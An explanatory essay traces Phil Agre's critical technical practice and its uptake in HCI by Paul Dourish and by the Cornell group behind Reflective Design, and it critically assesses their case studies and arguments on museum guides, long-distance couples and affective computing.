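# Paul Dourish, Reflective Design and Critical Technical Practice

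## Agre's critical technical practice and how Dourish came to it

Critical technical practice is a way of doing technical research in which people who build computer systems also examine their field's assumptions as part of their daily work. Phil Agre, who earned his doctorate at MIT in 1988 while working in its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and later became a social scientist, coined the phrase and set out the idea in a book and a chapter, both published in 1997. He meant it for artificial intelligence, but it caught on more in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, was among those who brought it to HCI.

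*Reflective Design*, a 2005 conference paper by Phoebe Sengers, Kirsten Boehner, Shay David and Joseph "Jofish" Kaye of Cornell University, proposed that technology design should support critical reflection by both designers and users. Dourish did not co-write it. The four authors thank him and several other colleagues in the acknowledgements, and his own *Publications* page does not list the paper. He did co-write the next paper in the proceedings, "Affect: From Information to Interaction", a paper on emotion by Boehner, Rogério DePaula, Dourish and Sengers (pages 59 to 68, following *Reflective Design* on pages 49 to 58). Because Boehner and Sengers co-wrote both papers, it is easy to credit Dourish with *Reflective Design* by mistake.

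### How "planning" came to cover everything

Agre's complaint about AI began with its vocabulary. The AI he knew was the symbolic kind of the 1970s and 1980s, whose researchers wrote rules and data structures by hand. Agre (1997) argued in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* that the field's purpose, in practice, was to build systems whose operation people could narrate in words for the mind, such as "reasoning," "learning" and "planning." A word like "planning" has an exact definition in terms of the program's data structures and procedures, but it also keeps its everyday meaning. Researchers need the everyday meaning too, because a program described with a made-up verb would impress nobody.

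Agre uses an ordinary morning to explain the theory of the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, from whose 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* AI researchers learned how to talk about action. A woman dresses, eats breakfast and answers her letters. Each activity divides into smaller ones, such as putting on a shirt, socks and shoes, and those divide again until the analyst reaches movements simple enough to count as primitive actions. The result is a tree that describes the morning. In their theory, the morning had this structure because a tree of the same shape existed in her mind and she carried it out, much as a computer executes a program. The theory thus turns a description of behaviour into a mechanism that causes it. Agre found the same slide, from a representation to the thing it represents, in much of the field's work.

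Suppose a critic objects that she followed no such plan. She put on the shirt that was lying on the chair, filled the kettle because she saw it was empty, and opened the post because it was next to the toast. The planning researcher can reply that something made her fill the kettle before she switched it on, and that whatever did so was a plan. Miller and his colleagues had defined a Plan as any hierarchical process that can control the order of a series of operations, without saying what a process is. In this loose sense, the claim that she had a plan cannot be false, and Agre regarded it as a habit of speech rather than a hypothesis. In the laboratory, though, the same researcher uses "plan" to mean a symbolic data structure that a program builds and then runs. The critic is denying only that she had a plan of this kind, but the researcher hears a denial that any coherent process lay behind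 her morning, which sounds like behaviourism, the school of psychology that AI's founders had revolted against.

The looseness was useful because it let researchers carry a technique from story-telling to medical diagnosis to shopping trips, and Agre did not think anyone was cheating. But it also made alternatives very hard to think of, as he knew from experience. As a graduate student he tried to find something new to say about how a machine might learn concepts. Every attempt led back to the idea, already worked out by other people, that the possible definitions of a concept form a mathematical lattice and the learner moves around it as evidence comes in. It took him years to see that this idea was inescapable only for someone who already thought about concepts, evidence and learning as the field did.

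Agre eventually came to the view that people improvise, continually deciding afresh what to do. In *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), he contrasts this point by point with the planning view, which treats the world as a string of problems that a sensible person must anticipate. Agre thought daily life was mostly benign and familiar, and that the woman's mornings resemble one another because her surroundings, and her dealings with them, stay much the same from day to day. Representations have a place in this picture (a shopping list does influence a shopping trip), but they do not mechanically determine what happens. He called the planning view mentalism and the alternative interactionism. Sengers and colleagues would call each a core metaphor, a basic picture through which a field frames its problems.

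### Notebooks, RA and Pengi

Agre's idea of improvisation came from notebooks in which he recorded episodes from his own days in exhaustive detail, such as washing the dishes or taking out the trash. He had started them because he wanted examples of real-life planning. AI researchers had long used introspection for inspiration, but they tried to observe their own thinking, whereas Agre recorded what had happened. With a fellow student, David Chapman, he developed a method of inventing names for what he saw that were more general than a single episode but more specific than a general theory. One of these was the "hassle", a small, recurring problem in a routine, such as cutlery that slides toward the garbage disposal during the washing-up. After writing out one hassle in full, he began to notice similar ones elsewhere, and he also noticed that his routines changed as he paid attention to them.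 He kept this up for a couple of years.

Agre was bound to find hassles because he was looking for them, but he said that writing out a whole episode always raised further questions he had not been looking for. That is a reasonable defence of the notebooks as a source of ideas. The diaries of one MIT graduate student are weak evidence of how people in general act, but AI researchers did not require him to claim more, because where an idea came from did not matter to them if the program ran. To find words for what he was seeing, he read outside the field, starting with AI's critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. They led him to Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. At first he could read these texts only as bad specifications for a machine.

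Agre also needed a program, because an AI dissertation rested on one. His program, RA, worked in the "blocks world", a simulation of toy blocks that AI researchers used as a standard test. A conventional planner would compute the entire sequence of moves and then execute it. RA reasoned through its situation again at every moment, in what Agre called a running argument. This would be very slow if every moment were new, so RA stored the lines of reasoning it had already followed and replayed them when the same premises recurred. This suits a world where most moments resemble earlier ones, which is how Agre thought of everyday life.

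Chapman wrote the second program, Pengi, with some help from Agre toward the end. Pengi played a video game as a cartoon penguin, improvising much as the first program did but with a much more sophisticated model of vision. Agre also used it to illustrate deictic representation, in which a program identifies a thing by its role in the current activity, such as "the one in my way", rather than by a permanent name.

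A few years later Agre looked at both programs again and decided that they had kept a perspective he had meant to leave behind. Each related to its world from directly above, as if from infinitely far away, and touched it only through a cartoon hand in RA and the penguin in Pengi. AI researchers routinely drew diagrams from this angle, which makes it seem natural for an agent to have the whole scene in view. RA's blocks even had their names, A, B and C, written on them, so the program's symbols were attached to the objects from the start and nobody had to explain how. Pengi's vision did not provide everything at once, but Pengi had no body and so no real location, which made every part of the screen potentially relevant all the time. The game was also too random and hostile to offer stable patterns to rely on. Pengi could keep track of an individual object only by following it across the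 screen, much as RA kept track of a block by its name.

A program with a body and a kitchen to work in might have avoided some of this trouble, since the missing body is half of Agre's diagnosis. But nobody had made him adopt the view from above. He took it over from the blocks world and the video screen without noticing, even though he had spent years looking for this sort of assumption. He did not call either program a failure. He thought both contained technical methods that might last, and AI researchers later absorbed work in this style as one more approach.

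### From revolution to a cycle of impasses

Agre's colleagues usually answered his criticisms by saying that if his alternative was so good, he should write programs that beat everyone else's. He thought this was wrong, though he could not at first say why. Part of the trouble was that AI stood between science and engineering. Its researchers made claims about knowledge and learning, as scientists do, but when a critic said they had misunderstood these things, many replied as engineers, for whom the only proper criticism is a system that performs better. Agre also pointed out that a field that accepts only papers with new working systems will lose a good deal of useful criticism, even if it cares only about better systems.

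RA and Pengi had shown Agre how hard it is to create an alternative to an existing practice, and he gave four reasons. First, the assumptions behind a practice are difficult to see, and they include the conventions of diagrams and papers as well as the technical methods. Second, someone who sees an assumption and has an intuition about what should replace it must still turn that intuition into a new kind of artifact or a new way of building one. Third, colleagues can describe the result in the old terms, so that it looks like nothing new. RA decides again what to do at every moment, for example, but an observer can always say that it has very short plans. Fourth, a system worth building needs several methods, so the builder combines the new one with existing ones, which pull it back toward the familiar design.

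Agre at first believed in a revolution in AI. So much of what was wrong with the field seemed to follow from mentalism that he thought it could discard that foundation, along with everything built on it, and start again. By 1997 he had concluded that trained researchers absorb too many habits of speech and work to drop them by decision, any more than an American could decide to start being Thai. He proposed a slower process, in which the intellectual value of programs lies in how they break down. A researcher builds something, gets stuck, and asks whether the difficulty is superficial or a symptom of some confusion that runs through the field. If it is a symptom, the diagnosis leads to revised ideas, a fresh start and eventually another impasse to learn from.

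Agre also advises critics. When a project seems to rest on a mistaken view of people, they should work out what practical trouble the mistake ought to cause, then look for that trouble in the technical work and interpret it. This is a good discipline because it ties philosophical objections to things that happen in a laboratory. But if nobody has reported the trouble, Agre suggests asking why people have overlooked it, and he doesn't mention that the critic might be wrong. He lists places where the trouble might be hiding, including notation, vague language and the design of experiments. His main safeguard is that critics have to keep building things themselves, because they will find it harder to insist that their own program shouldn't work if it keeps working.

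Agre therefore asked practitioners to take on a "split identity", with one foot in the craft of design and the other in criticism of it. He knew this was uncomfortable and would take more than individual resolve. People would also need ways of talking, careers and networks of colleagues that could support work that both insiders and outsiders would find strange. He added that this was probably no longer his own path.

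### Dourish's route

Dourish came to the same problem through ethnomethodology. In the mid-1990s he was a computer scientist at Rank Xerox's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, working with the ethnomethodologist Graham Button. Ethnomethodology, the school of sociology that Garfinkel founded, studies how people produce orderly conduct from moment to moment and make it recognisable to one another. Older sociology tended to explain that order by rules and norms that people follow. Suchman had brought ethnomethodology into computing in 1987 with a critique of planning, and by the 1990s its practitioners were regularly studying workplaces and reporting problems with the software. *Technomethodology* (Button and Dourish, 1996) describes one such case, a print shop whose operators used informal tricks to even out slack and busy periods. New workflow software enforced a formal model of the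 job that left no room for these tricks, and the shop missed deadlines and ran up overtime.

Ethnomethodologists were good at explaining such failures afterwards, but they had less to offer designers, who have to invent things that will change the practices ethnomethodologists describe. Usually the sociologist went into the field and the engineers questioned him when he returned. Button and Dourish remark that this leaves the ethnomethodology in the ethnomethodologist's head. Engineers could also work from his written analysis. Button and Dourish wanted designers to go further and use ethnomethodology's concepts to rethink the basic concepts of their own field. They called this "technomethodology", a name they later conceded was rather whimsical.

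The fullest example is in Dourish and Button's *On "Technomethodology"* (1998). A user drags some files onto a folder. The progress bar reaches 40 per cent, and the copy fails. The folder is actually on another machine across a network. The user cannot tell whether the computer has read 40 per cent of the files, written 40 per cent of them at the far end, or moved all of them 40 per cent of the way. The folder icon looks the same whether the disk is local or remote, because software abstractions are meant to hide such differences. People, by contrast, act in ways that let others see what they are doing as they do it. So Dourish and Button proposed that a system should offer a running "account" of its own activity. For copying, the account would show data passing through a series of points, with the progress bar tied to a specific one. They offered this as an illustration of the approach rather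 than as a tested product.

Like Agre, Dourish and Button drew on Suchman and Garfinkel and wanted ideas from outside computing to change the field's fundamental concepts, planning in his case and abstraction in theirs. But their 1998 paper cites nothing by Agre, so shared reading explains the likeness better than borrowing does. Their aims also differed somewhat, since Agre built programs partly to find out what was wrong with the field's foundations, while Dourish and Button were trying to supply better ones. In Dourish's systems papers of the 1990s, such as Dourish, Adler and Smith's *Organising User Interfaces Around Reflective Accounts*, "reflection" means software that holds a working representation of its own behaviour. Critical reflection, by contrast, means bringing unconscious assumptions to awareness so that people can choose whether to keep them.

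Dourish (2001) makes his debt to Agre explicit in *Where the Action Is*, which credits critical technical practice as a major inspiration and carries an endorsement from Agre. The book brings together two lines of HCI research, one that puts computing into physical objects and another that brings sociology into interface design, and argues that both rest on embodiment. For Dourish, embodiment covers not just having a body but the way physical and social events unfold in real time and space, in a world where people are already busy. He draws on phenomenology, the philosophical tradition of Heidegger and Alfred Schutz, which rejects the separation of mind from body. On this argument, philosophers came to picture the mind as a detached reasoner because they attended to the moments when a problem needs solving and ignored the other 99 per cent of life. Agre had said much the same about planning.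 For design, this means that users create meaning as they interact with a system and with each other through it, so designers should not try to fix the meaning in advance.

Readers did not always take it that way. A little over ten years later, in *Where the Action Was, Wasn't, Should Have Been, and Might Yet Be*, Dourish wrote that his greatest frustration was the belief that "embodied interaction" meant computing with physical objects. He had intended it to cover the ordinary mouse and keyboard as well. Agre would have recognised the problem, since readers had fitted a new way of looking at interaction into a category they already had. Dourish also judged the chapter on design to be the weakest in the book. This matters to anyone who reads the book as critical technical practice, in which building is supposed to be as important as criticism.

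In April 2004, Dourish, Janet Finlay, Sengers and Peter Wright ran a workshop called "Reflective HCI: Towards a Critical Technical Practice" in Vienna at CHI, the main conference in HCI. Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, announced that it would explore for HCI the critical reflection that Agre had wanted for AI. Michael Mateas, who considered his own AI work a critical technical practice, quoted Agre's demand that such a practice "embrace the impossibility of foundations" and put all its concepts and methods at risk. One of the workshop papers suggests what participants thought HCI was taking for granted. Blythe and Light (2004), in *Usable Reflexivity*, observed that the field partly measures its success by what industry can use, and that many of its researchers aim for "better" products, meaning ones that perform better.

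Two years later, Sengers, Dourish and John McCarthy (the HCI researcher, not the AI pioneer) organised a workshop in Montréal. Their paper for it, *Reflective HCI* (2006), had a more ambitious aim, which was to develop a systematic research agenda. HCI had spread from the ergonomics of one person at a desktop computer to social life, emotion and aesthetics, and had picked up methods from other disciplines. The organisers wanted to examine the assumptions and values that came with each method, and to ask how HCI had emerged as a discipline. The abstract defines *Reflective HCI* as research that "integrates technical practice with ongoing critical reflection", which is close to Agre's formula with the name of the field changed. The short bibliography lists Agre's book, Dourish's *Where the Action Is* and, from the year before, *Reflective Design*.

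## The 2005 proposal to make reflection a goal of design

By 2005, HCI researchers had repeatedly found that their field was overlooking something. Researchers who automated office work had missed the politics of the workplace and the complexity of jobs that looked routine. Studies of users' thinking had neglected their emotions. More recently, critics had complained that methods developed for the workplace risked making the rest of life more like work. Sengers and colleagues noticed that each omission had been hard to see because it followed from a view of people that HCI researchers took for granted. They also noticed that each discovery had given designers something new to build. In *Reflective Design*, they proposed looking for such omissions as a regular part of design, and they wanted users to take part.

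### Why users should reflect too

"Reflective Design" uses "reflection" to mean critical reflection, an idea it takes from critical theory, in which it includes Marxism, feminism, racial and ethnic studies, media studies and psychoanalysis. It traces the idea back to the Enlightenment, when philosophers urged people to reason for themselves instead of accepting the word of the Church. Later thinkers saw a difficulty with this advice, because people reason from assumptions they have never examined, and those assumptions affect what they notice before they begin to reason. If the politics of race, gender and economics have shaped those assumptions, reasoning more carefully from them may not reveal that influence.

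The authors connect reflection with freedom because people who have never noticed an attitude have not chosen it, and might reject it if they did notice. Computers can spread such attitudes widely, because designers build in values they are unaware of and their decisions shape the details of everyday life. A designer who becomes aware of these values can make a better product, but if only the designer reflects, users still live with values somebody else picked for them. So the authors treat users' reflection as something a design should produce, as well as a way to improve the design.

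They also thought reflection involved more than learning facts. Someone who knows about factory farming sees the meat counter differently, and feminism can change what it is like to shave one's legs. They wanted technology to similarly change how people experience what they are doing.

### Debts to other kinds of design

Sengers and colleagues took from participatory design a way of working with users. In its best-known project, UTOPIA, Swedish and Danish researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on a page-layout system for newspapers, using rough mock-ups and games about the organisation of work so that the workers' existing skills would shape the result. Sengers and colleagues admired this but saw that such a collaboration brings out the values on which designers and users disagree, while the values they share can go undiscussed. Designers may therefore have to raise questions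 that users have not asked and may not like. The group also drew on value-sensitive design, Batya Friedman's method for identifying human values and building them into a system, but wanted reflection itself to count as a core value.

Critical designers, following Tony Dunne and Fiona Raby, make objects to unsettle people rather than satisfy them. For example, Bill Gaver and Heather Martin's Dawn Chorus is a proposed bird feeder that would train wild birds to sing the owner's favourite songs. It is supposed to make people think about human domination of nature, but they may dismiss it as ridiculous or take it as support for that domination. Gaver's later "ludic" design, which treats play as a way of finding new values, is gentler. For a Dutch housing project with a reputation for crime, he and his colleagues made benches that displayed slogans written by elderly residents. People could sit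 on them, and the residents were enthusiastic about them.

Sengers and colleagues drew on Donald Schön, who wrote about how professionals think, for the idea that reflection happens in the middle of work. His standard example is an architect who has to see the problem differently when the situation "talks back." Surprise often sets off this kind of reflection. Sengers and colleagues wanted to cause the surprise deliberately, but without explicitly prompting people to reflect.

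### Agre's method in four steps

They take their main method from Agre and summarise it in four steps. A designer finds the core metaphors of a field, notices what they leave at the margin, inverts them so that the margin becomes the centre, and builds a technology on the result. Their example is Agre and Chapman's turn from abstract cognition to everyday improvisation. The summary probably draws on the second chapter of Agre's book, which has sections called "Metaphors in technical work" and "Centers and margins".

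Sengers and colleagues changed Agre's critical technical practice in three ways. They extended it to users as well as designers. They applied it throughout design and use, whereas they thought Agre used it only at a technical impasse. They also gave critical aims the same weight as technical ones, because they read Agre as valuing reflection mainly for the technical progress it brings.

The extension to users is new. Agre and Chapman spent several years trying to provoke reflection in others, but their audience was AI researchers. The point about impasses is only partly right. In the introduction to his book, Agre hoped that rigorous reflection would become "an integral part of day-to-day technical work", which suggests that he did not want to reserve it for impasses. Still, impasses were especially important in the research cycle he recommended, because they helped to show which assumptions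 were causing trouble. Designers who reflect without an impasse are free to question more, but they have less help in finding out whether they have questioned the right thing.

The claim that Agre valued criticism for its technical results is the weakest part of the reading. In his 1997 chapter, Agre argued that AI, like any field, needs room for critical reflection, partly because it makes moral and ethical discussion legitimate. He called the philosophical criticism that accompanied his programs an intellectual contribution in its own right. He also wrote that his dissertation came largely from a passion to explain to his colleagues how AI's concepts had cut them off from an authentic experience of their own lives. "Reflective Design" has a very close aim for users.

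Sengers, Kaye and colleagues had already said in *Culturally Embedded Computing* (2004) that Agre's goals were mainly to improve technology. But Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers later wrote in *Double Binds and Double Blinds* (2015) that his primary goal was to analyse the limits of AI's philosophical ideas and offer a new conception. In an interview that Hertz published in *Conversations in Critical Making*, Sengers drew a narrower contrast that fits Agre's text better, saying that he criticised technology from within and was less concerned to bring in particular kinds of political or cultural critique.

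The four steps also make inversion sound easier than Agre found it. By 1997 he had given up hope of a fresh start. In *Dependency maintenance*, a chapter of his book, he explains that inherited practices reinforce one another, and he advises starting with the most familiar methods, applying them to new ends and studying where they fail. In another chapter, *Metaphor in practice*, Agre (1997) argues that technical language is unavoidably metaphorical, and he looks for problems in his own replacement vocabulary as well as the old one. Sengers and colleagues partly agree. They say that inverting a metaphor often means doing something different rather than the opposite, and that their own principles create new margins.

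### Visitors who thought they had nothing to say

Boehner and Sengers tried the approach on handheld guides for art museums, working with Geri Gay of Cornell's Human-Computer Interaction Group. Designers of such guides usually tried to "optimise" a visit by supplying more information or tailoring it to the visitor. The group thought this left out much of what happens in a museum, including people's emotions and the presence of other visitors. They first added a channel where visitors could leave their own comments beside the curator's. Visitors rarely used it, and when the researchers asked why, a common kind of answer was "I don't feel like what I have to say is of value." Visitors, like the designers of earlier guides, had learned to expect experts to talk and novices to listen.

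The group then turned to what visitors were already doing. One design showed the collective mood of the museum as a cloudscape, and another used birdsong to mark areas of absence or contemplation. In a third, Imprints, visitors designed a personal mark when they borrowed a guide, and the guide left the mark with every object they looked up. Later visitors could ask who had made an object, how it was made, and who else had visited it. One person found an object that only one other person had visited and wondered whether that visitor might be "a kindred spirit".

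In *Imprints of Place*, Boehner, Thom-Santelli and colleagues (2005) studied the system through interviews and usage logs. They found that visitors responded well despite some usability problems, and used it to personalise the visit and to be aware of others. This is decent evidence that visitors can enjoy something a standard guide does not offer, but weaker evidence of critical reflection, since wondering about a stranger is not the same as questioning who gets to speak in a museum.

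The project's clearest critical insight came from the designers themselves, and they reached it because the comment channel failed. Sengers and colleagues say that Agre's method alone would not have produced this study, because existing guides delivered information reasonably well and there was no impasse to overcome. But once they had built something, they got stuck, worked out why and started again, much as Agre recommended. They also concede that ludic design alone might have led to the same designs, but they think critical theory helped them see the politics of the museum and encouraged them to build on existing experiences instead of inventing new ones.

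### A circle that fades over twelve hours

The other case began with couples who live apart. Kaye, who led it, and some of his collaborators had been in such relationships. HCI had a tradition of designing for individual users, and the neighbouring field of computer-supported cooperative work had one of designing for groups, but nobody had a tradition of designing for couples. Engineers tend to expect a communication device to become more valuable as more people own one, and the team wanted to see what would happen with a device that did not scale. They interviewed couples in depth, had them sketch their own devices, and settled on the smallest possible message, a single bit.

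The Virtual Intimate Object was a small circle in the Windows taskbar. When one partner clicked it, the other's circle turned bright red. It dimmed quickly at first, then slowly, and was transparent again after twelve hours. Another click restarted the cycle. A partner could therefore tell roughly when the other had last clicked, but had to work out what the click meant.

Five couples tried it and kept daily logbooks with questions about the device, the relationship and the study itself. Participants said what sound the object would make if it could, drew their ideal version, and rated it on seven-point scales for how intimate, embarrassing and enchanting it was. They also invented two scales. One person added "driving us apart" and gave it a 4. The authors read the 4 as something like irony, a way of criticising the researchers without giving offence. A survey analyst would often treat it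 as no opinion, and the person could also have been unsure.

According to the server logs, at least some couples used the circle heavily. Kaye, Levitt and colleagues (2005) concluded from logs and journals that users found the one-bit device a valuable and rich channel, even though they had email, instant messaging and the telephone. They suggested that its narrowness encouraged people to keep reinterpreting it. The team had doubted beforehand that one bit could carry intimacy. The results from a handful of couples show that it can for some people, but not how common this is or whether it lasts after the novelty wears off.

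The pilot also cannot separate the effect of the circle from that of the logbook. Anyone who answers questions about a relationship every day is likely to reflect on it, even without the circle. The researchers came to regard the logbook as part of the experience, and they noted that a later study should look at the effect of the survey by itself. When asked to name the researchers, participants offered both "Intimacy Dream Team" and "Mysterious Watchers", and one accused them of spreading computer dependency to the general public. The researchers took this scepticism as a sign that they had encouraged reflection. They may well have been right, since the accusation comes closer to critical theory than anything the museum visitors said. But if both enthusiasm and suspicion count in the device's favour, it is hard to think of an answer that would have counted against it.

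### Six principles and six strategies

The authors used these cases and earlier work to develop six principles, which are aims, and six strategies for reaching them. Under two of the principles, designers should use reflection to find and change the limits of their field's practice and to understand their own role in it. The couples project exposed one such limit, the assumption that users come singly or in groups. It also made authors who had been in long-distance relationships think about how their needs as users related to their work as designers. Two strategies match these principles. One is to invert metaphors and cross disciplinary boundaries, as with a communication device that does not scale. The other is to build technology as a probe, which works somewhat like a social scientist's experiment, except that the designers also expect to learn about design.

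Two more principles are that designers should help users reflect on their lives, and that technology should support scepticism about its own working. Reflective Design applies the second especially to systems that monitor people, which should not become the final authority on what a user is doing. One strategy for this is interpretive flexibility, which means leaving users room to decide what a system and its output mean. The circle left a lot of room, since only the couple could say what a click meant.

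Such freedom can also leave people unsure what to do. *Culturally Embedded Computing* describes Miro, an animation projected on an office wall to evoke the mood of the building. Most people wanted to know which input produced which change, and they kept asking the researchers for the "right" interpretation. Another installation, a machine that responded to postcards with drawings and sounds, intimidated some users, particularly older people and those less used to computers. So the authors pair interpretive flexibility with giving users licence to participate, by starting from something familiar. Visitors had to become critics to use the comment channel, whereas with Imprints they only had to choose what to look at.

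The remaining principles are that reflection belongs within action and that dialogue between designers and users can deepen it. The authors disagreed with some in HCI who had concluded that a usable tool leaves no room for reflection, based on Heidegger's observation that people use a hammer without thinking about it until it breaks. Curators normally study data about visitors after the visit, but Imprints gave it back to visitors while they were still walking around, a strategy the authors call dynamic feedback. The last strategy is to seek rich feedback from users by making evaluation part of the design, as the logbook did with its home-made scales.

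The authors valued dialogue because they did not want designers to stand apart from users and hand down opportunities for reflection. The museum visitors corrected them early on by declining to comment. It is less clear what a designer should do if visitors think the matter over and still prefer to listen to the curator. By the authors' definition that would be a success, because the visitors would have chosen their role, but the usage log would look the same as if they had never thought about it.

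### Limits the authors admit

Sengers and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies generate many possible designs but provide no way to judge when one is better than another. They say value-sensitive design helps a little because it favours designs that promote justice and human flourishing, but it does not determine which is better when two designs do both in radically different ways.

Evaluation is harder still, because if users help decide what a system means, designers have no benchmark in advance for whether it works. The authors still wanted to be able to say when and how a design had failed, and they were developing methods for this. They also acknowledged that "reflection" was a loose term. Users, designers and evaluators can all reflect, on the activity or on the technology, and it can be hard to say what doesn't count as reflection.

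They claim little generality for their findings, because they preferred to study a few people closely in realistic settings. They feared that reducing such experiences to something reproducible would lose most of what was interesting about them.

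## Dourish's argument about emotion and the cultural meaning of computers

In *Affect*, which follows *Reflective Design* in the 2005 proceedings, Boehner, DePaula and colleagues examined affective computing, a field whose researchers build systems that detect or respond to emotion. Rosalind Picard of MIT launched the field with a book in 1997. She and other advocates of emotion complained that HCI had modelled people in purely computational terms, as if they only reasoned and performed tasks. Boehner, DePaula and colleagues agreed, but thought affective computing had added emotion to the old picture of the mind without changing that picture. The same four authors extended the argument to measurement in *How emotion is made and measured* (2007).

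These papers are the most developed example of Agre's method in Dourish's work. The 2007 paper doesn't cite Agre, so this classification is based on the work's structure.

### An inner state, like reasoning

Picard drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied people whose brain injuries had left them less able to feel emotion. Damasio found that practical decisions depend on emotion. Someone who never gets frustrated, for example, has nothing to make her stop weighing two imperfect options and pick one. So emotion belonged in any serious theory of intelligence, and Picard concluded that computers should take it into account.

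*Cognitive and Cultural Views of Emotions*, which DePaula and Dourish wrote for a meeting in early 2005, compares two diagrams. One, from a standard 1983 HCI textbook, shows the mind as an information processor. The other shows the three-level model of emotion that the design writer Don Norman published in 2004. Both put everything that matters inside one body, between the eye and the hand. Two diagrams are a small sample of a field, but Agre had also found hidden assumptions in how researchers draw things.

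Since Suchman's critique of planning, many in HCI had stopped treating reasoning as a private process that runs between perception and action. Affective computing presented itself as a further step away from that view, yet it described emotion in the same terms, which Dourish found ironic. Boehner and her co-authors called this the informational model, which treats emotion as a distinct state inside a person that a machine can detect and pass on without loss. In their alternative, the interactional model, people work out what they feel by expressing it and seeing how others react.

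DePaula and Dourish supported the alternative with an argument about rationality. Garfinkel had studied juries and described how jurors show one another that their positions are rational. On this view, rationality comes out of social life, so irrationality must too. Since Western thought associates emotion with irrationality, they concluded that emotion is equally social. This is the weakest step in the case, because a category can be social without the things in it being social. Gardeners define weeds by contrast with crops, for example, but dandelions would still grow if nobody made that distinction.

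### Dror's physiologists and Lutz's islanders

Better support comes from history and anthropology. The historian Otniel Dror studied how physiologists took up emotion in the late nineteenth century, when their culture saw emotion as feminine, spiritual and out of control, and the laboratory as masculine and orderly. The physiologists made emotion safe to study by turning it into numbers and graphs, and they preferred subjects who could produce a clear emotion on demand. Boehner and colleagues concluded from this that scientists came to think of emotion as biological and measurable because they could not imagine studying it any other way. They found a similar discomfort with emotion in Picard's preface, which describes an education that gave her "a pride that shuns the 'touchy-feely'".

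Dror's history helps explain why laboratories studied some aspects of emotion and neglected others. It can't show that the measurements were wrong, since people may adopt a method for poor reasons and find that it works. Boehner and her co-authors accept that science can be part of a culture and still produce useful knowledge. They object that physiologists set aside whatever was personal, changeable or hard to measure, and that researchers in affective computing then adopted what was left as if it were the whole of emotion.

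The anthropologist Catherine Lutz lived on Ifaluk, a Micronesian atoll whose people have an emotion called *song*, which she translates as "justifiable anger". A person feels it when someone takes more than a fair share of a communal meal, shirks group work or fails to respect an elder. Adults tell boisterous children to stop or they will make others *song*. Westerners tend to see anger as antisocial, but *song* holds the community together by reminding people of their obligations.

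In *Responsibilities and Implications*, Dourish (2007) thought a software designer who simply added *song* to the list of emotions for users on Ifaluk would miss the point. Doing so rests on a "taxonomic" view of culture, which sorts people into groups with different traits. He preferred a "generative" view, in which culture gives people the means to experience an emotion at all. Without some idea of what justifies anger, he wrote, a person couldn't tell anger from indigestion, and Western anger depends on such ideas as much as *song* does.

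Lutz's fieldwork is good evidence that the occasions for anger, and its moral standing, differ between societies. It is a larger claim that culture produces the feeling itself, and someone could accept everything Lutz observed and still think that the same bodily reaction underlies both *song* and anger. Dourish's other main example is Lila Abu-Lughod's study of Bedouin in Egypt's Western Desert, who keep a stoical reserve in ordinary talk but mutter or sing short fragments of poetry full of longing and joy. Dourish takes this to show people making their social world through emotional performance. But the Bedouin themselves regard the poems as a truer window into the soul than everyday behaviour, which seems to give some support to the older view that emotion is an inner state with an outward expression.

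### The office mood on the wall

Boehner and Sengers had worked on systems of both kinds, so the group could compare the models in practice. Miro, the animated painting on an office wall, used an online survey to ask people in the building whether they felt happy or sad, tired or "wired". Software combined the answers and changed the picture to match. The background moved toward yellow for happiness and blue for sadness, and fast-moving dots meant a high-energy office. The designers chose these mappings because they expected people to find them intuitive.

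When the researchers asked about the display, people said that it was not easy to read and did not seem to capture the right mood. But passers-by often stopped in pairs or groups and tried to decode it together. One told another that the display was showing a lot of stress because of the grant deadlines at the National Science Foundation. This was wrong according to the survey data, but the colleague heard about the deadlines, which the survey couldn't pick up, and the two moved toward a shared idea of how people in the office were feeling.

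The designers learned something from this observation that an accuracy score would have hidden, but it is only one quoted conversation, with no count of how many others went the same way. A random animation might have started the same conversation. If the office was actually calm, the two colleagues had agreed on something false. Miro's viewers had also wanted a correct answer, so that expectation did not come only from engineers.

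Affector started from the conversations. It was a video window between two friends' adjoining offices. Cameras and software picked up light, skin colour and movement in each office, and the friends wrote rules that turned these into distortions of the picture, such as inverted colours, coarse pixels or ghostly trails behind a moving person. The friends decided what a distortion suggested about the person next door and adjusted the rules until the picture fitted their sense of each other. The software itself had no representation of mood. The designers took this idea from Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who argued that a machine can behave in ways people call intelligent without an elaborate internal model of the world.

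The evaluators recorded figures such as the number of interactions and used them to get the users talking about their experience. They did not check whether Affector got a mood right. Sengers, Boehner and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evaluating affector* that the same people designed, used and evaluated the system. This suits a system that depends on an existing friendship, and it probably gave them detail that strangers would have missed. But people who have built a device to help them reflect on each other are very likely to do so when they use it. Affector shows that someone can build a working system on the interactional model, but it is little evidence of whether other people would want one.

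Two messaging systems by other researchers show the difference in a more ordinary setting. FAIM filmed a person writing an instant message, classified the face as one of seven states, such as happy, confused or disagreeing, and sent a cartoon face with the text. EmoteMail took photographs as someone typed an email and put a stark black-and-white version beside each paragraph, with a colour to show how long the paragraph had taken, and left the reader to interpret both. A friend might recognise a scowl as concentration, whereas FAIM would have had to assign one of its seven labels, though a stranger might do better with the label. The two camps were also less separate than this comparison suggests, since Boehner and her co-authors refer readers interested in EmoteMail to a paper that Picard co-wrote.

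### When the heart rate overrules the person

The most original part of the 2007 paper is about how researchers come to trust a physiological measure. For example, researchers who want to use heart rate to tell pleasant experiences from unpleasant ones show people pictures from a standard set with known emotional ratings and look for a pattern in their heart rates. Then they ask the people whether they felt positive or negative. If the answers match the pattern, the researchers accept heart rate as a valid measure.

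From then on, researchers can stop asking people how they feel, because a sensor runs continuously without interrupting anyone. They also begin to list the problems with self-report: people forget, try to please the experimenter, can't find the words, or describe their feelings so moderately that statistical differences are hard to detect. Researchers now treat the self-reports they used to validate the heart rate measure as less reliable than the measure itself. The second step, as Boehner and her co-authors put it, "erases its tracks". If a player says she enjoyed a video game and the sensor readings suggest she was bored, the researcher may now trust the readings.

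They contrast this with the Sensual Evaluation Instrument, a set of hand-sized sculpted objects, some spiky and some bulbous. Players pick up the objects during a game to express how they feel, and afterwards they explain their choices. No object has a fixed meaning, and two players may use the same one for different feelings, so the evaluator has to work out the meaning with the player.

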